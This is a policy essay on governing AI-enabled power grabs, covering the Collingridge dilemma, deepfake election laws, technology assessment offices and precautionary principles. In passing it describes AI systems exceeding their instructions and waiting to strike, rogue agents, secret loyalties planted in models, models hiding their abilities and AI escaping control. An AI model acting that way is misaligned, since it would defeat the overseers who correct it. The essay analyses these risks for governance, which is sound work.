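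Counting on a usable warning is risky. An AI system may exceed its instructions at any stage of its development, but a careful plotter can wait until success is likely. The first serious attempt could also happen in the country with the best AI, where success would matter most. And legislators often assume that what happened in a weaker democracy could not happen in theirs.

In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, it plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or someone compromises them, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong. That could work well for another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but if the cause were a plot inside an AI company or the White House, some of those contacts might be involved.

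## Can safeguards be designed before the threat is understood?

If no usable warning comes, legislators have to base safeguards on forecasts. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

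*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the lead pollution. By the time everyone could see the damage, decades later, whole cities depended on driving. More research in 1908 would probably not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only once people use them widely and build them into the economy.

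### Knowing too little: election deepfakes

Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, to mislead voters on a large scale. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls talk of the "first AI election" and warnings that fake videos and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood the United States. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI was making it worse.

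The expected flood of election deepfakes did not come. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in that year's elections worldwide. They found that half involved no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a voice clone to talk to voters. They estimated that a photo editor or voice actor could have produced something similar to each of the other 39 for a few hundred dollars at most. In a separate collection of American election misinformation, "cheap fakes", such as a real speech slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk, were seven times as common as AI-made content. VICE cites an Alan Turing Institute study that found only 27 viral AI items in European elections that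 year, mostly seen by people who already agreed with them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the forecasters misunderstood what limits misinformation. They argue that fakes were already cheap to make and that people mostly believe the ones that fit their existing views, so better fakes change little. Counts like these cannot measure how many votes changed, and WIRED's list may have missed cases. A researcher quoted by PolitiFact thought deepfakes had helped stir up hostility between the parties. But the forecasters predicted mass deception, and nobody has found evidence of that.

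The warnings returned for the 2026 midterms, for example in WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025). This time campaigns did use a lot of AI. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported more than 200 AI-made advertisements by late October. Groups spent at least $187 million on them, according to an estimate in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Many were openly absurd, including one that showed a Michigan Senate candidate plotting inside a Trojan horse. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists NHPR interviewed saw no decisive effect, though this was only their impression. One of them expects voters to be unable to tell AI advertisements from real footage by 2028, so the original forecast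 may still come true, but a legislator who believed it in 2023 would have been at least several years early.

California passed three laws on AI-generated political content in September 2024, according to National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). One requires political committees to label advertisements that contain AI-generated material. AB 2839 banned the knowing distribution of "materially deceptive" AI election content and let almost anyone who received it sue. AB 2655 required large platforms to block such content.

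Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 a month before the election, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). He struck it down in August 2025 because it also covered satire and political commentary, though he accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections (The Washington Times, 2025). That same month, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) permanently blocked the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. An appeal was pending in July 2026.

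Other states had similar trouble. In January 2026 a judge struck down Hawaii's law requiring disclaimers on deceptive political advertisements (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a resident who wanted to post an AI image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels" but held back because the law would have required a label. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political group accused of breaking the state's new law on AI deepfakes in elections (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

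Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes has survived so far, but no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election, without the consent of the person shown and with the intent to influence the result, if a reasonable person would think the deepfake was real. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) describes an appeal by two challengers. One labels his videos as parody, so the judges held that the law does not cover them. The other, a state legislator who had voted for the law, waited 16 months to sue.

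Partly because legislators did not know which fakes would do harm, some wrote definitions broad enough to cover jokes. Older rules worked better against the best-known deepfake of 2024, a call in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The recording cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million under deceptive-call rules that applied whether or not he had used AI, although a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

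This record is a poor guide to some other safeguards. American courts protect political speech unusually strongly, and a rule requiring companies to audit their AI systems would restrict much less of it. Some forecasts about AI have also been right, including the warnings about disobedient agents that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

### Acting too late: why control fades

Technologies become hard to change mainly because other things come to depend on them. Removing cars from a city would also mean changing its roads, shops and housing. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists further obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competitors can become so intent on improving one design that they stop considering others. Experts may defend the technology they know. In the 1930s, for example, the scientist Robert Kehoe dominated research on lead in the environment,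 and his findings led to an incorrect exposure limit. Large projects are also slow and expensive to redirect, especially if they need specialised infrastructure, as nuclear power does.

Planning for growth can make dependence worse. Collingridge described how electricity planners built extra power stations in case demand rose. Consumers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which seemed to prove the planners right.

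To see how this could happen with AI in government, suppose a welfare ministry has 4,000 caseworkers who decide disability benefit claims. It buys an AI system from a single supplier and steadily cuts its staff. Hiring and training a caseworker costs €30,000. An experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, and those recruits can train others the year after, so the workforce can at most triple each year.

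| Year | Caseworkers left | Cost of returning to 4,000 | Years needed to train them | State of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | €6 million | 1 | All files are in the ministry's own database |
| 2 | 2,800 | €36 million | 1 | New files are in the supplier's format |
| 3 | 1,500 | €75 million | 1 | The ministry has closed its old database |
| 4 | 600 | €102 million | 2 | Other agencies read the files through the supplier's system |
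| 5 | 200 | €114 million | 3 | Only the supplier has an up-to-date version of the detailed rules |
| 6 | 40 | €119 million | 5 | Most current claimants have no file written by a person |

Between the fourth and sixth years, the cost of hiring rises by only a sixth, but the training time more than doubles because hardly anyone is left who can teach the job. During those five years, the ministry would have to keep paying the supplier it was trying to leave, and the supplier could charge more as a result.

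Reversal would also have opponents. At €50,000 per caseworker, the ministry is saving €198 million a year in wages by the sixth year, before software costs, and the finance minister has already spent the money on something else. The officials who chose the system do not want to admit that they wasted money on it. The supplier has lobbyists, and many claimants like the faster decisions.

Suppose a new prime minister tells the supplier to delay claims from towns that voted for the opposition. In the first year, thousands of caseworkers could have noticed, and some might have refused or told a newspaper. By the sixth year only 40 are left to notice, so this check has disappeared without anyone having to plan a power grab. A court could order the ministry to switch the system off, but that would stop new claims for everyone.

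### Choices that are cheap to correct

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, though some parliaments have created technology assessment offices to try this approach. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can soon undo. He also advised governments to keep several alternatives available, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and choose options with low fixed costs when they cannot tell what a reversal would cost. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, applies the same idea to legislation.

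The ministry could hire two suppliers, keep its files in a format it controls and keep some caseworkers deciding claims by hand. Keeping 600 of them instead of 40 would cost €28 million a year, about a seventh of the wages saved, and would shorten the time needed to retrain the workforce from five years to two.

Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide whether such a sacrifice is worthwhile. That decision requires forecasting how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do, which Collingridge thought impossible. Croy is less pessimistic about prediction because few technologies are wholly new. Forecasting the effects of electric cars in 1990, for example, was much easier than forecasting those of cars in 1908. He concludes that developers should always pursue some correctable options, but need not make every option correctable. A partial forecast of this kind is enough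 for the ministry, which can foresee that it may one day want to change supplier without knowing who might abuse the system.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to help control it, but did not explain how to decide who counts as affected or how they could influence more powerful groups. Later writers have tried to supply a procedure. Supporters of "anticipatory governance", such as the political scientist David Guston, want societies to prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on one prediction. "Responsible innovation", which the European Union adopted as a theme in its research funding, asks researchers and funders to explore possible harms, consult the public, question their own motives and change course in response.

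Genus and Stirling think that work on responsible innovation mostly neglects accountability, and that public consultation often has little effect on the main decisions. This weakness is serious when the danger is an abuse of power, because a prime minister could consult every claimant in the country and still give the supplier the same order. They acknowledge that Collingridge's preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems that need large, urgent changes, such as climate change. It would be equally hard to apply to AI if systems became much more capable between one step and the next.

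### If nobody is left to correct the mistake

Collingridge's remedy assumes that someone will still be able to notice and undo a mistake. Genus and Stirling quote him as saying that learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". A successful power grab removes those vetoes, and the remaining ruler does not regard the result as a mistake.

The possibility of an irreversible seizure of power makes waiting much less attractive. Normally, a government that waits finds a threat harder to control but has better information about it. After an irreversible seizure, nobody in that country could use the information. If the seizure were hard but possible to reverse, waiting would still have some value, though the country could spend decades under a dictatorship.

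A legislature can know that a mistake would be permanent and still not know which rule would prevent it. The argument from permanence could also support a safeguard against any catastrophe that someone can imagine. The deepfake laws show how easily legislators can be wrong about the form a danger will take.

The risk that a power grab cannot be reversed is a reason to prioritize safeguards that keep later correction possible. A government can see, without knowing which route a plotter would take, that one supplier and 40 caseworkers would be easier to control than two suppliers and 600 caseworkers. Independent courts and elections that the government can lose also keep correction possible, so they are useful against many kinds of power grab.

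Under Collingridge's definition, the two cases also pose different difficulties. The ministry's dependence on its supplier is easy to see but takes years to undo. A secret loyalty in an AI system might be easy to remove if the company still had an earlier version without it, but auditors might never find it. Spare staff and alternative suppliers would therefore help the ministry most, while protection against secret loyalties depends mainly on better detection.

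Safeguards should also be judged by how easily they can be reversed if they prove mistaken. Judge Mendez suspended AB 2839 about two weeks after California's governor signed it, so that mistake was fairly easy to correct. An agency with the power to shut down AI companies could be much harder to abolish, because it would acquire staff, a budget and political allies, and the incumbent might come to find it useful.

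## Have institutions created to look ahead changed what governments did?

Several parliaments have set up offices to reduce the ignorance behind the Collingridge dilemma. These offices practise technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to advise a legislature or government. They can be judged on accuracy (whether their forecasts were right), uptake (whether governments used the forecasts), independence (whether the people under study could influence the findings) and survival. So far they have been better at identifying problems than at changing decisions, and they have rarely examined how their own governments might abuse a technology.

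### The US Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s Congress got most of its technical advice from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often had to rely on the scientists who had designed a programme and would spend its money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to give itself an independent source of advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites Peter Blair, who wrote a book about the office, as saying that many people saw it as part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Nixon.

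A board of six senators and six representatives governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and each party always held half the seats. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss him. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested. Only a committee chair, the board or the director could request a study, though chairs could also make requests for the minority party.

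OTA's staff defined the question, hired outside specialists, consulted panels of experts and interest groups, and sent drafts out for review. The finished report set out several policy options without recommending one. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 for most of OTA's last decade, and the annual budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. In just over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

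The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) never fully settled whether its main job was to warn Congress early or to help committees with their current business. The encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment* says that its second director, the former Republican governor Russell Peterson, wanted more autonomy and had OTA publish its own list of priorities. Setting its own priorities suited early warning, but OTA still depended on the committees for support.

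### Why Congress closed it

After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was under threat, recounts that Republican leaders argued the Congressional Research Service could take over many of OTA's duties. Congress stopped OTA's funding in 1995. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that the office had "done a good job" but thought it duplicated other agencies' work.

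Defenders replied that those agencies did different work. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the General Accounting Office, as the GAO was then called, employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. The engineering professor Jon Peha later argued that the National Academies usually tell Congress what to do, while many members want a reliable account of their options.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a stronger case when they said it was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived after Congress had decided. OTA's staff partly made up for this by giving briefings and testimony before a study was finished.

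The accusation of bias centred on a 1984 study that cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of putting politics first, but also praised the office's independence and quality controls. OTA's director asked three experts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defence.

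Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so most of the House chairs who could request a study were Democrats. The studies could therefore be accurate while the choice of subjects reflected one party's interests. The evenly divided board gave both parties a say in how OTA worked, but it could not stop a majority in Congress from cutting the budget. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out.

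### A forecast about state surveillance

One study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) dealt directly with state power. In 1983 Robert Kastenmeier, the Democratic chair of a House subcommittee on civil liberties, asked how new technology was changing electronic surveillance. OTA answered in October 1985 with *Federal Government Information Technology Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*.

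Of the 142 parts of federal agencies that answered OTA's questions, 35 used or planned to use electronic surveillance. Agencies also reported 85 computer systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, with about 288 million records on 114 million people, though OTA may have counted some people more than once. None of the systems' operators gave OTA the statistics it requested on the records' accuracy. OTA also found that the 1968 wiretap law, written for telephone calls, gave emails little or no protection at most stages between sender and recipient.

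The witnesses at the House hearings included CTIA (1985), the mobile-phone industry's trade association, and Fred Weingarten, who managed OTA's work on communications. Weingarten explained that surveillance had always needed a lot of labour, which discouraged governments from using it on whole populations, but that computers able to understand speech and images might remove that limit. He said this 28 years before Edward Snowden's disclosures. Researchers on AI-enabled power grabs now have the same worry, that governments will no longer need many people to help them.

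OTA foresaw how mass surveillance could become practical. But it wanted an unclassified study, so it did not examine surveillance for national security and left the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA out of its survey. Snowden later exposed the NSA's surveillance programmes.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act became law in October 1986, a year after the OTA study, but the bill's earlier history suggests that OTA had less influence than this timing implies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces the law to a 1984 letter in which Senator Patrick Leahy asked the attorney general whether the wiretap law covered email. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)* lists a related House bill from October 1984 and the main bills from 19 September 1985, five weeks before Kastenmeier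 released the study. The Senate committee quoted OTA on the weak protection for email, so the study at least gave the bill expert support. OTA may also have influenced the bill earlier, since Kastenmeier both requested the study and sponsored the House version.

Congress acted on only some of the options in the study.

| OTA's option | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Protect all telephone calls equally | Covered digital and cellular calls in 1986, but not the radio part of cordless calls until 1994 |
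| Protect data sent between computers | Did so in 1986 |
| Protect email at every stage as strongly as letters | Required a warrant for messages stored for up to 180 days, but not for older ones |
| Regulate video surveillance at least as strictly as wiretaps | Left it out |
| Extend the computer crime law across state lines | Did so in a separate 1986 law |
| Create a board to oversee government databases | Did not, though a 1988 law made agencies set up internal boards to review data matching |

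The parts that passed had powerful supporters. CTIA wanted legal certainty because customers were asking whether their calls were private. AT&T, IBM and the American Civil Liberties Union also backed the bill, and the Justice Department liked it because it let investigators use wiretaps for more crimes. No industry stood to gain in the same way from a board that monitored the government's databases.

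Weingarten had warned that defining each service separately in law would be like "trying to write with ink on flowing water", and the email rule soon fell behind the technology. In 1986 providers often kept copies of messages for about three months, as the Senate committee noted, so a six-month limit covered most of them. Once people began leaving years of email with their providers, most of their messages fell outside the stronger protection. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant anyway.

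### What other parliaments tried

Congress gradually rebuilt some of OTA's work inside GAO. A trial project in 2002 studied the use of fingerprints, face recognition and similar methods at the border. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science team with 49 people and planned to expand it to up to 140. GAO had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. Congress has never passed a separate law giving GAO this job, but the team has some protection, though not much, because it belongs to an agency that Congress needs for other reasons. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, but the final law kept it level.

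Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with private donations, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. It is best known for four-page briefings, which avoid OTA's slowness but leave less room for original research. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German parliament's technology assessment office since 1990, and members from all parties agree on the topics. In 2011 the office warned that within days of a long, widespread power cut, the authorities would be unable to supply people with essentials. The German parliament passed its first general law on the physical protection of critical infrastructure only in January 2026, mainly to carry out an EU directive.

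In 1998 the European Parliament's technology assessment unit published a study by Steve Wright of the Omega Foundation, a British research group, that described ECHELON, an American-led network for intercepting communications. Wright claimed that the NSA routinely intercepted all email, telephone and fax traffic in Europe. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2001 that the network existed but was probably much less capable than some of the press believed. On 5 September 2001 the Parliament voted 367–159 for recommendations on privacy and oversight. The recommendations were not binding, and the attacks on New York and Washington six days later made governments want more surveillance. In 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, another inquiry by the Parliament complained about the lack of follow-up. The 1998 study was closer to exposure than to forecasting, since the network was already running.

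Finland's parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee's 17 members reply. Ministers therefore have to discuss long-term problems in public. However, the committee seldom handles bills and cannot make the government act, and it has survived partly because it has too little power to threaten anyone.

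Hungary's parliamentary commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints, demand documents and intervene in environmental court cases. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. From January 2012 the party merged Fülöp's office into that of a general human rights commissioner, leaving a deputy to speak for future generations. The same reform ended the data protection commissioner's term early. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that ending the term early was illegal because EU law protects the independence of data protection authorities, but no such law protected Fülöp's office.

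### The government AI institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Unlike OTA, both belong to the executive branch. Their staff can test models before public release, which gives them better evidence than most earlier foresight bodies had.

The British government renamed its AI institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a joint team with the interior ministry on criminal misuse. The institute can't order companies to change anything, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has real influence. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several vulnerabilities it found in their models, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Such close ties help the institute get its advice adopted, but they make it harder for it to investigate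 the government.

The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The second change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

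Staff changes have done more damage than the name changes. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026) reports that an acting head was appointed. In May the centre announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer adds that the centre had little influence when the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, though the centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier.

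In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would soon answer to two presidential advisers. A month later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's according to the Associated Press, or about a sixth according to Transformer. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings.

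Neither institute's published remit includes abuse of AI by its own government. The American centre studies cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and misuse by hostile actors. The British institute's research agenda covers similar dangers, along with crime, manipulation and AI systems that escape control. Some of this work would still help against a power grab, since a test for models that conceal their abilities might also reveal that a model is secretly loyal to someone. But if the head of government had ordered that loyalty, the testers would be reporting it to the person responsible. Developers also often give the American centre versions of their models with some safeguards removed, so its staff already have access that a plotter in the White House would want.

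### Foreseeing and acting

In most of these cases, somebody saw the problem in time, but the government acted late or only in part. These examples can't give a reliable failure rate, because people remember the warnings that came true. The experts who expected deepfakes to overwhelm the 2024 elections were wrong, and politicians who ignore a forecast may have good reasons.

Legislatures have also become less able to use advice. In a 2019 study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this kind of decline reinforces itself, as visible emergencies take money and experts away from prevention until nobody is left who can do it. Sahoo's dates for a point of no return come from a simulation built on his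 own assumptions, so they are not evidence. He proposes giving preventive bodies constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. That would probably have saved OTA in 1995, but not Hungary's commissioner, because Orbán had a supermajority.

When foresight fails, it is usually because governments don't act on warnings. Abuse by governments themselves is a partial exception, because official bodies have seldom looked for it. OTA left out the intelligence agencies, and the AI institutes study misuse by others. Most of the detailed work on AI-enabled power grabs comes from private groups such as Forethought, which ministers don't have to answer. An official body could fill the gap if it worked for the legislature, could examine the security services and had a right to a public reply from the government, but none of the bodies discussed here has had all three.

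## Is it reasonable to regulate a harm that has not yet happened?

A government that takes a forecast seriously must still decide whether the forecast justifies a new law. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over pollution and public health. The debate centres on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full proof is not enough reason to do nothing about a serious harm.

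### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act, so a legislator can still vote against a bill because it costs too much.

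Strong versions of the precautionary principle do require action. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote one at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares with the Rio text. The Wingspread statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor or reversible one, and calls for precautions even if science has not fully established the cause. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the potentially harmful activity.

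Suppose an army wants to buy robot soldiers. Under the weak version, parliament could not reject an audit for secret loyalties merely because nobody has ever found a weapon with a secret loyalty. The strong version would require the manufacturer to prove that the robots could not help anyone seize power. No manufacturer could prove this, because it depends partly on who commands the army in ten years.

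### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify spending money on prevention. But in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both.

This criticism applies well to AI-enabled tyranny. If a government leaves AI companies alone, an executive might plant a secret loyalty in a company's systems. If it takes control of the best models, a president might use them against opponents. If it halts AI research at home, a foreign autocracy might overtake it. A strict reading of the strong version rules out all three policies.

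Sunstein thinks people miss this because they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both the probability of a bad outcome and the side effects of preventing it. After the accidents of 2026, a rogue AI agent is much easier to picture than an official who misuses an emergency power over AI companies.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. The rule gives companies a reason to research the hazards of their own products. American law already treats new medicines this way, and companies still develop them, because a clinical trial can show that a drug is safe enough. The law could likewise require an AI developer to show that it kept its training records and let outsiders test the model, but no trial could show that the model would never help a tyrant.

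### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A government that allows only what people have already proved safe gives up this way of learning. It also spends money on imagined dangers, leaving less to recover from unexpected ones. Wildavsky thought prevention made sense for dangers that people can predict and know how to stop.

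His advice suits many government uses of AI. A ministry that tries a system in one benefits office can learn how it fails before using it everywhere. But as the philosopher Robert Goodin had already pointed out in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), trial and error works only if the mistakes are small and easy to correct, and a successful power grab would be neither.

### Which worst cases deserve attention

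A principle that allows action without proof also needs a way to exclude far-fetched dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that governments do not prepare for an alien invasion. They compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty for disbelief makes it rational to believe in God even if the chance that he exists is tiny. Someone could use the same reasoning to defend almost any restriction by imagining a bad enough tyranny.

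The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to set limits. He started from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule leads to silly choices. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, another yields 15 or 5, and the better result is 99% likely in both cases. Someone following maximin takes the first option because 6 is more than 5, even though the second is worth 14.9 on average and the first only 6.99. Gardiner therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls.

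| Gardiner's condition | Does AI-enabled tyranny meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | Yes |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Yes for a ban on armies loyal to one person, but no for a halt to AI research that could produce new medicines |
| The rejected options could lead to unacceptable outcomes | Yes, but the cautious option must not risk tyranny too |
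| The threat is realistic | Partly: coups are common, but AI cannot yet replace an army |

The conditions support some safeguards and not others, which is more useful than a single verdict on whether to regulate AI.

Another weakness of maximin is that it can lead people to reject a precaution because it might not work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but might also be unnecessary or useless, and would harm animals that drink there. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with the iron and −12 without it, so someone following maximin would leave the lake alone. Someone following a different rule, minimax regret, would compare each result with the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances, then choose the option with the smaller maximum shortfall. That maximum is 5 with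 the iron and 7 without it, so they would add the iron.

An AI audit poses the same choice, since a plotter might succeed despite it. The worst case with the audit is tyranny plus the audit's cost, so maximin counts against it. Under minimax regret, the audit is worthwhile if the harm it could prevent is more than twice its cost. Minimax regret therefore supports uncertain safeguards better than maximin does.

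Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which Steel takes to mean consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also forbid it. Efficiency favours the consistent precautions with the least harmful side effects.

Consistency is especially hard to achieve when the feared harm is tyranny, because the usual remedy is to give the government more power. Suppose a legislature decides to prevent anything that could plausibly help someone seize power. An agency that shuts down AI companies on the president's orders fails Steel's test, because a president could use it to seize power. An audit whose results go to both parties in parliament would probably pass.

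Sunstein later defended narrower principles of his own in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case, after weighing the costs and dangers of the precaution itself. When a harm would be irreversible, he thinks it is worth giving something up to keep options open while people learn more. This second principle supports the same safeguards as Collingridge's advice to keep several alternatives available.

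### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing AI restrictions on forecasts. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI gradually too, especially where errors are dangerous, which should give institutions time to adjust.

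"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, concentrated power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments matter more than the risk of a machine escaping control. It calls a risk "speculative" if further research might show that its true probability is zero, and it puts catastrophic misalignment in this category. A power grab is not speculative in that sense, since people attempt coups regularly. But whether AI could let a ruler do without human helpers is still an open question that research could help answer.

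In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they distrust estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Forecasters can justify a probability with similar past cases or a reliable model, but this risk has neither. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% by 2100, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. We can't tell from track records which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%. They conclude that such estimates cannot justify limits on freedom, because a democratic government must give people reasons they could not reasonably reject.

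Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is weaker against forecasts of power grabs, because researchers can count hundreds of past coups and self-coups, though all of them relied on human helpers. But it applies fully to the 23% estimate of extreme power concentration, which combines one author's guesses.

They recommend resilience, which they define as the capacity to deal with harm. This includes preparing before the harm occurs, so their approach is not purely reactive. Many of the measures they list are no-regret measures: a stronger free press, technical experts in government, transparency rules for AI developers, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition, several regulators instead of one, and models that anyone can download. They admit that these last measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

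They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on downloadable models. They think the necessary knowledge is already too widespread and that such limits would leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of services relied on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all. Nonproliferation could also create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

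In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policy should need a stronger justification if it restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They tolerate some restrictions, including export controls on chips, but ask advocates of tougher ones to say where they would stop. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep tightening its rules.

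They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Judges and later officials undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

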